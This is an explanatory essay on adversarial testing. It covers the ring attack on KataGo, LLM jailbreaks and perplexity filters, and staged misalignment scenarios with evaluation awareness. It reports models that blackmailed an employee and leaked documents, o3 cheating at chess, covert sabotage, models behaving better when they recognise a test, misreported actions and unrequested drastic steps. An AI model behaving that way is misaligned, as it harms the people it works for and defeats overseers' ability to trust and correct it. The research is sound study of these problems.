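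The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, so it didn't look ahead before moving. The attacker claimed a small corner and scattered a few weak stones elsewhere. KataGo passed too early, and the attacker also passed, which ended the game. Under the computer rules used, the weak stones prevented KataGo from counting the area around them. People would normally agree that those stones were dead, remove them and declare KataGo the winner.

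Many readers thought this was a trick. On Reddit, the most popular comment, by ThatSpysASpy, called the games "pretty unconvincing" and assumed that KataGo had trained on ordinary human rules. Wang, Gleave and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained on several sets of rules, that the match used the most common set, and that they had turned off the options that make it pass in a more human way. KataGo had therefore made a real mistake under the rules it was given, but the critics were right that the mistake had little to do with skill at Go as people play it.

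Wang, Gleave and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, so the researchers trained another. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture, often one move before.

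This time the scoring rules made no difference. The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected version of KataGo when it played without search. KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, the ordinary version is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs could beat the attacker, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than become good at Go.

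Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an amateur Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat Leela Zero, another strong program. The trained attacker had won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, because it chose its moves as if its opponent would play like KataGo.

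In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an outside commentator called the passing trick uninteresting but the ring attack robust and general. Pelrine's wins are the strongest evidence for that view of the ring attack. He could explain the weakness, exploit it repeatedly and adapt the attack to another program, much as a computer-made patch had led Casper and colleagues to the traffic light.

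The ring attack also shows that a lack of incidents can be weak evidence that a system is secure. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it or used it to analyse games. As far as Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Finding it took a large computer search, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but afterwards people could exploit it by hand. Real attackers may therefore copy an attack that they would never develop themselves.

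### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker gradually stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used 32 visits per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program. The retrained attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

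In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one of these defences, they alternated for nine rounds between training the defender against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new defender. They then tested the final defender against the last attacker and one trained separately.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
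|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring attack, last of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so every program in the table played well above human level. In the attack without a ring, the attacker got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeated positions to stop it from recovering. The ring attacker was trained separately, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

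The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, to see whether the weakness came from the network's design. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training by self-play, in which a program only faces opponents that play as it does and may never have to learn about rings.

The defences did help. The undefended KataGo lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move. The May 2024 version lost 56% with about a fifteenth as much search, even though less search normally makes KataGo easier to beat. But the defences mostly protected against attacks the program had already seen. People find the different rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against, yet the programs, which had trained on many examples, could still lose to a ring with a slightly different shape.

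## Language models: meaningless strings and staged scenarios

Unlike Go programs, which accept only legal moves, chatbots accept any text a person types. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to answer such a request anyway. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) extended the idea of adversarial examples from image classifiers to these models and examined whether their training withstands inputs designed to defeat it. That same year, Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find seemingly meaningless strings that made models comply with requests they normally refused.

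No ordinary user would type these strings, so they are as unnatural as a pixel perturbation. But limiting the size of the change has no obvious purpose here. With images, the limit keeps the original label correct, whereas a language model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb however the request is worded. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, while a harmful answer is a failure whatever the input was.

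The doubt about validity therefore concerns the output rather than the input, because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. If an attacker supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the attacker has learned nothing. Researchers usually have another language model decide. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compared six automatic judges with human labels on 2,000 answers. The most accurate judge agreed with people 92% of the time but missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks, and the least accurate missed 52%.

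### Filtering improbable text

An obvious objection to nonsense strings is that a developer can detect them and block them. The usual tool is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. Boreiko and colleagues used a simple version that looks only at neighbouring tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a model reads. A stretch of eight tokens contains seven neighbouring pairs, and its perplexity is:

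perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

P₁ is the probability that the second token follows the first in ordinary text, P₂ that the third follows the second, and so on. If each token follows the one before it 1% of the time, the perplexity is 100. Boreiko and colleagues estimated the probabilities from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. Their filter rejected a prompt if any eight consecutive tokens had a perplexity above 38,276, and 99.9% of ordinary prompts passed.

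The filter reduced the success of two nonsense attacks, GCG (the method of Zou and colleagues) and PRS, to effectively zero, but neither was designed to evade it. Other researchers had meanwhile developed attacks that produce more fluent text, and the filter did little to stop those.

Boreiko and colleagues then changed all five attacks to search only among texts that would pass, and tried them on ten openly available models with 300 harmful requests. The figures are average success rates.

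| Attack | Text it adds or writes | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Nonsense, plus a fixed template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Nonsense | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Fluent | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Fluent | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Fluent | 10% | 10% |

So nonsense is easy to filter only if the attacker doesn't know about the filter or doesn't adapt to it. The adapted nonsense attacks still did better than the fluent ones. Most of that lead comes from PRS, which also places the request inside a fixed template that may explain some of its success. GCG, which has no template, beat AutoDAN by only five percentage points. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so these rates can't be used to predict how often the attacks would work on today's leading chatbots.

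When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the filter to let through only 95% of ordinary text, it became hard to get PRS to succeed more than 25% of the time against one of the models, Llama 2 7B. But the filter would then block about 50,000 of every million ordinary prompts, compared with 1,000 under the looser limit.

The filter also rejects natural text. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests into other languages, and the filter rejected 0.3% of the English versions, 29.0% of the German and 68.7% of the Finnish. The content was the same each time, so the difference came from the language. The trillion tokens came from a collection that was officially English only, so the filter treats much ordinary Finnish as too improbable to be real.

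A filter can also compute perplexity with the target model itself. On Llama 2 7B, PRS succeeded 62% of the time against either kind of filter, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation when the filter used the target model. Boreiko and colleagues considered that a false sense of security. The extra computation does deter some attackers, but that does little good if another attacker runs the attack anyway and publishes the result.

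### A measurable problem or the real one

Like the Lp budget, the perplexity limit gives researchers a rule that makes attacks comparable. Rando and colleagues think the field badly needs such rules. They argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers, and that researchers had not solved the problem even for image classifiers.

Part of their argument concerns how attacks are found. Automated searches found stronger attacks on image classifiers than people did, but human experts often still find the strongest attacks on language models, using methods such as role play or a long conversation that steers the model gradually. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore fail against a patient person. Evaluations can also mislead. A model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe, and a defence that filters answers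 in much the same way as the evaluation's judge can get a nearly perfect score while letting through the harmful answers that the judge also misses. Companies change their models without announcing it, so nobody can repeat last year's experiment on the same system.

Schwinn and colleagues concluded that researchers should study simpler and more measurable problems, even at some loss of realism. Rando and colleagues agree when the goal is scientific understanding, and they doubt that anyone who can't make progress on a narrow, formal problem will solve the full one. But they treat security as a separate purpose with a different standard. If an attack on a real product could cause clear and immediate harm, they consider it worth reporting even when nobody can measure "harmfulness" precisely. They ask each paper to state which of the two purposes it serves.

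They also set out the opposite view, that the problems have become harder because researchers are finally working on real ones. This view has some force, because a real attacker has no reason to keep perplexity below 38,276 unless the service filters inputs by perplexity. Some services may do so, since Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommends a perplexity filter for production use. Without a filter, results under the limit are still useful for comparing attacks, but they leave out strings that would work.

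### A scenario with no good way out

Researchers also test language models with staged scenarios, in which the text reads normally but the situation is contrived. The best known come from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers gave models a job at a fictional company and access to sensitive information. The model then learned either that the company planned to replace it or that the company's direction conflicted with its assigned goal. In one scenario, an email revealed that an employee who might obstruct the model was having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him.

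Models from several developers did so, and in other versions they leaked confidential documents to competitors. A forum post, *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, reports that the rate for Claude Opus 4 was 96% and that the scenarios took hundreds of iterations to develop. If researchers revise a scenario until models misbehave in it, the final rate is the success rate of an attack. It can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, for the same reason that scores on ImageNet-A can't be used to estimate how often a classifier misreads ordinary photographs.

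*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism of research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Those results looked impressive until Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

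Summerfield and colleagues suspected that staged scenarios prompt models in a similar way. They cited the blackmail study's own supplementary materials, according to which the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. In their view, the result proves that models can produce this behaviour but gives relatively little evidence of their propensity, meaning how inclined they are to do it when nobody has arranged the circumstances. They compared the model to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance is no evidence of what he does at home.

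Summerfield and colleagues also questioned whether the behaviour in some studies was wrong at all, which is the same problem as an invalid label on an image. Some researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to let itself be shut down, then report any resistance. For comparison, Summerfield and colleagues imagined a model that is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. It might waver between the two, and nobody would be alarmed. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. In the same study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accepted that as cheating.

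Blackmail is also clearly a wrong answer, even if the scenario left the model few others, because an employee about to lose their job would have no right to do it. The forum post therefore defends contrived tests, arguing that researchers need to know which circumstances lead to which actions, and that typical behaviour is a separate matter. As with a misread picture of a cat, one clear exception refutes the claim that training has removed the behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues accept that models can generate harmful behaviour, but they object to treating it as evidence of what models usually do.

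The comparison with an actor is less convincing when a model can take real actions. A gangster on stage fires blanks, but an agent with access to a real email account sends a real email, even if the text that led to it resembled fiction. The situation may also be more feasible than it looks, because an attacker could write the whole story into documents that an agent will read instead of waiting for it to arise by coincidence. This is a form of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions or other manipulative text in outside material.

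Even so, anyone who presents such a result as a security risk should provide a threat model, as with pixel perturbations. They should describe a real situation in which the language model could encounter similar text, what it could then do, and whom that would harm. This is fairly easy for a planted story. It is harder for an accidental version of the blackmail scenario, because so many unlikely things would have to coincide.

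The forum post suggests measuring how long people need to elicit the behaviour, as a rough guide to how likely it is in practice. That would help estimate the likelihood of deliberate misuse, but for accidents a developer would need something closer to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which start from a sample of ordinary queries.

A common alternative to staging a scenario is to ask a model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that this is a poor way to assess agents, because the model only describes its behaviour in a hypothetical case. A staged scenario at least gives the model actions to take and lets researchers see which it chooses.

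### Where the comparison with perturbations fails

Staged scenarios resemble adversarial perturbations in that researchers search for both, both are very rare in ordinary use, and both can refute a general claim without showing how often a model fails. Even so, a conclusion about one may not apply to the other.

Researchers can compare a model's response to a perturbed photograph with its response to the original. A scenario written from scratch has no original, so they have to construct a control, for example by removing the threat of replacement and leaving everything else the same. Without that control, they can't tell which part of the story affected the model's behavior. Summerfield and colleagues found that many studies had no suitable control.

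A more serious difference is that a language model may react to the artificiality itself. An image classifier may well give different answers to test pictures and real ones, but it has no information about what a test is or what the testers hope to see. Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, so they may recognize a contrived situation as a test. A model that does might behave better than it otherwise would, or worse if the situation reads like a story in which a machine turns on its owners and the model continues the story. An unrealistic scenario can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of bad behavior, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

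### When a model recognises a test

A model's recognition that it is being tested is known as evaluation awareness. Suppose that a model recognises a share a of its tests, misbehaves at a rate r₁ when it does and misbehaves at a rate r₂ when it doesn't. The test then measures:

observed rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Suppose r₁ is 2% and r₂ is 10%. A model that recognises 2% of its tests would have an observed rate of 9.8%, while one that recognises 90% would have a rate of 2.8%. The second model appears more than three times as safe, although it behaves just like the first whenever it doesn't recognise a test.

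Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a real case of this problem. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, worked with OpenAI on a training method that teaches a model to cite and apply rules against deception. They ran 26 tests of covert actions such as lying and sabotage. The training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for a smaller model, o4-mini.

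After the training, the share of runs in which the models mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Further experiments showed that reasoning about being evaluated made o3 less likely to take covert actions. In one test, Apollo asked o3 to grade a record of its own deliberately poor performance and told it that an honest grade would stop its deployment. Sometimes o3 answered honestly only because it had worked out that the situation was a test.

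OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* warns that models' growing awareness of being tested may confound the results. But the awareness that the models put into words can't explain most of the improvement. If the figures cover the same runs, it could account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which the rate of covert actions fell, even if every run in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have included a covert action. The rest must come from the training itself or from awareness that the model didn't express.

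In another experiment, Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run. The training was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, yet the share of runs in which the model explicitly mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. This was a single training run, but it suggests that awareness of being tested can grow as a by-product of making models more capable. Apollo also found that models often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly, and sometimes guessed it correctly and misbehaved anyway.

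Counting how often models explicitly mention being tested gives only a lower bound on how often they recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that models without a written reasoning stage mention tests less than 1% of the time but may still be able to recognise them, so it measures this ability by asking models directly. It also cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. These scores are the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

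Researchers can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal values of six models. For each model, the classifier could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

Summerfield and colleagues objected to describing such results as knowledge, since a network can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The objection is fair, because sorting transcripts on request is different from noticing a test while taking it. The classifier trained on internal values might also be picking up some superficial difference between the two sets of prompts. But a test can still lose its value if the model's behaviour depends on features that tests have and real use lacks, whether or not the model is aware in any deeper sense.

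Researchers have not settled how much a model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises mixed evidence. Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The first result seems to conflict with Apollo's experiments on o3, but the effect may differ between models and kinds of misbehaviour. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

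### Making tests harder to recognise

A model may suspect it is being tested because of the task or because of the setting. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that if a task looks suspicious but real users set the same task, the test still represents deployment, because the model will probably be equally suspicious there. The test is misleading if the suspicion comes from the test environment, such as a fake file system. To separate the two causes, the researchers summarised tasks from records of real coding work at the institute and ran them again in the test environment. Any difference in awareness of being tested between the original work and the rerun should come mostly from the environment.

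Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make the tests more realistic in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They worked with Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a situation and simulates everything the tested model sees. AI companies use Petri to look for misbehaviour before they release a model. In the new method, the auditor drafts several versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticises the drafts, and the test uses the draft that the copy finds most like real use.

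Ahlqvist and colleagues measured realism by showing the tested model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and asking which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test transcript half the time.

| Tested model | Test judged more realistic, standard method | Test judged more realistic, new method | Score for worrying behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
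| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The tests became more realistic, but the figure remained far from 50%. The same model helped write each test and then judged it, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences. But separate judges also found that the tested models were less likely to mention that they were being tested, though GPT-5.5 had rarely done so to begin with, which makes its change unclear. A second technique placed the tested model inside real software for coding agents, such as Claude Code, so its instructions and tools matched those in ordinary use. On coding tests, this raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, and combining the two techniques worked better than either alone.

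More realistic tests also found different misbehaviour. The standard tests tended to be blunt, while the realistic ones were longer and more gradual. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused when a test made the harm explicit. In the realistic versions, it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, even after identifying the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't taken, partly because longer tasks gave it more opportunities to do so.

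GPT-5.5 changed in the other direction. Much of its worrying behaviour in the standard tests consisted of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down, and had nobody to turn to. The realistic tests never combined these conditions, and there GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead.

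These results support both sides of the argument about contrived scenarios. The standard tests overstated how readily GPT-5.5 would take drastic steps, the kind of error Summerfield and colleagues feared. The blackmail scenario also combined strong pressure with a lack of alternatives, so relaxing those conditions might lower its rates too. But the artificial tests were too reassuring about the two Claude models, because the harm was easy to spot and refuse.

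One drawback is that the auditor's more realistic steps often strayed from the misbehaviour the test was supposed to cover, especially with GPT-5.5, although realism also improved in tests that stayed on topic. Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computation to run longer audits, with 235 turns instead of 30, and picked out the most worrying branch of each. These branches contained worse behaviour than the realistic tests but looked less like real use. They recommend the longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, at least while models rarely seem to game their tests, and the realistic tests where gaming is a concern.
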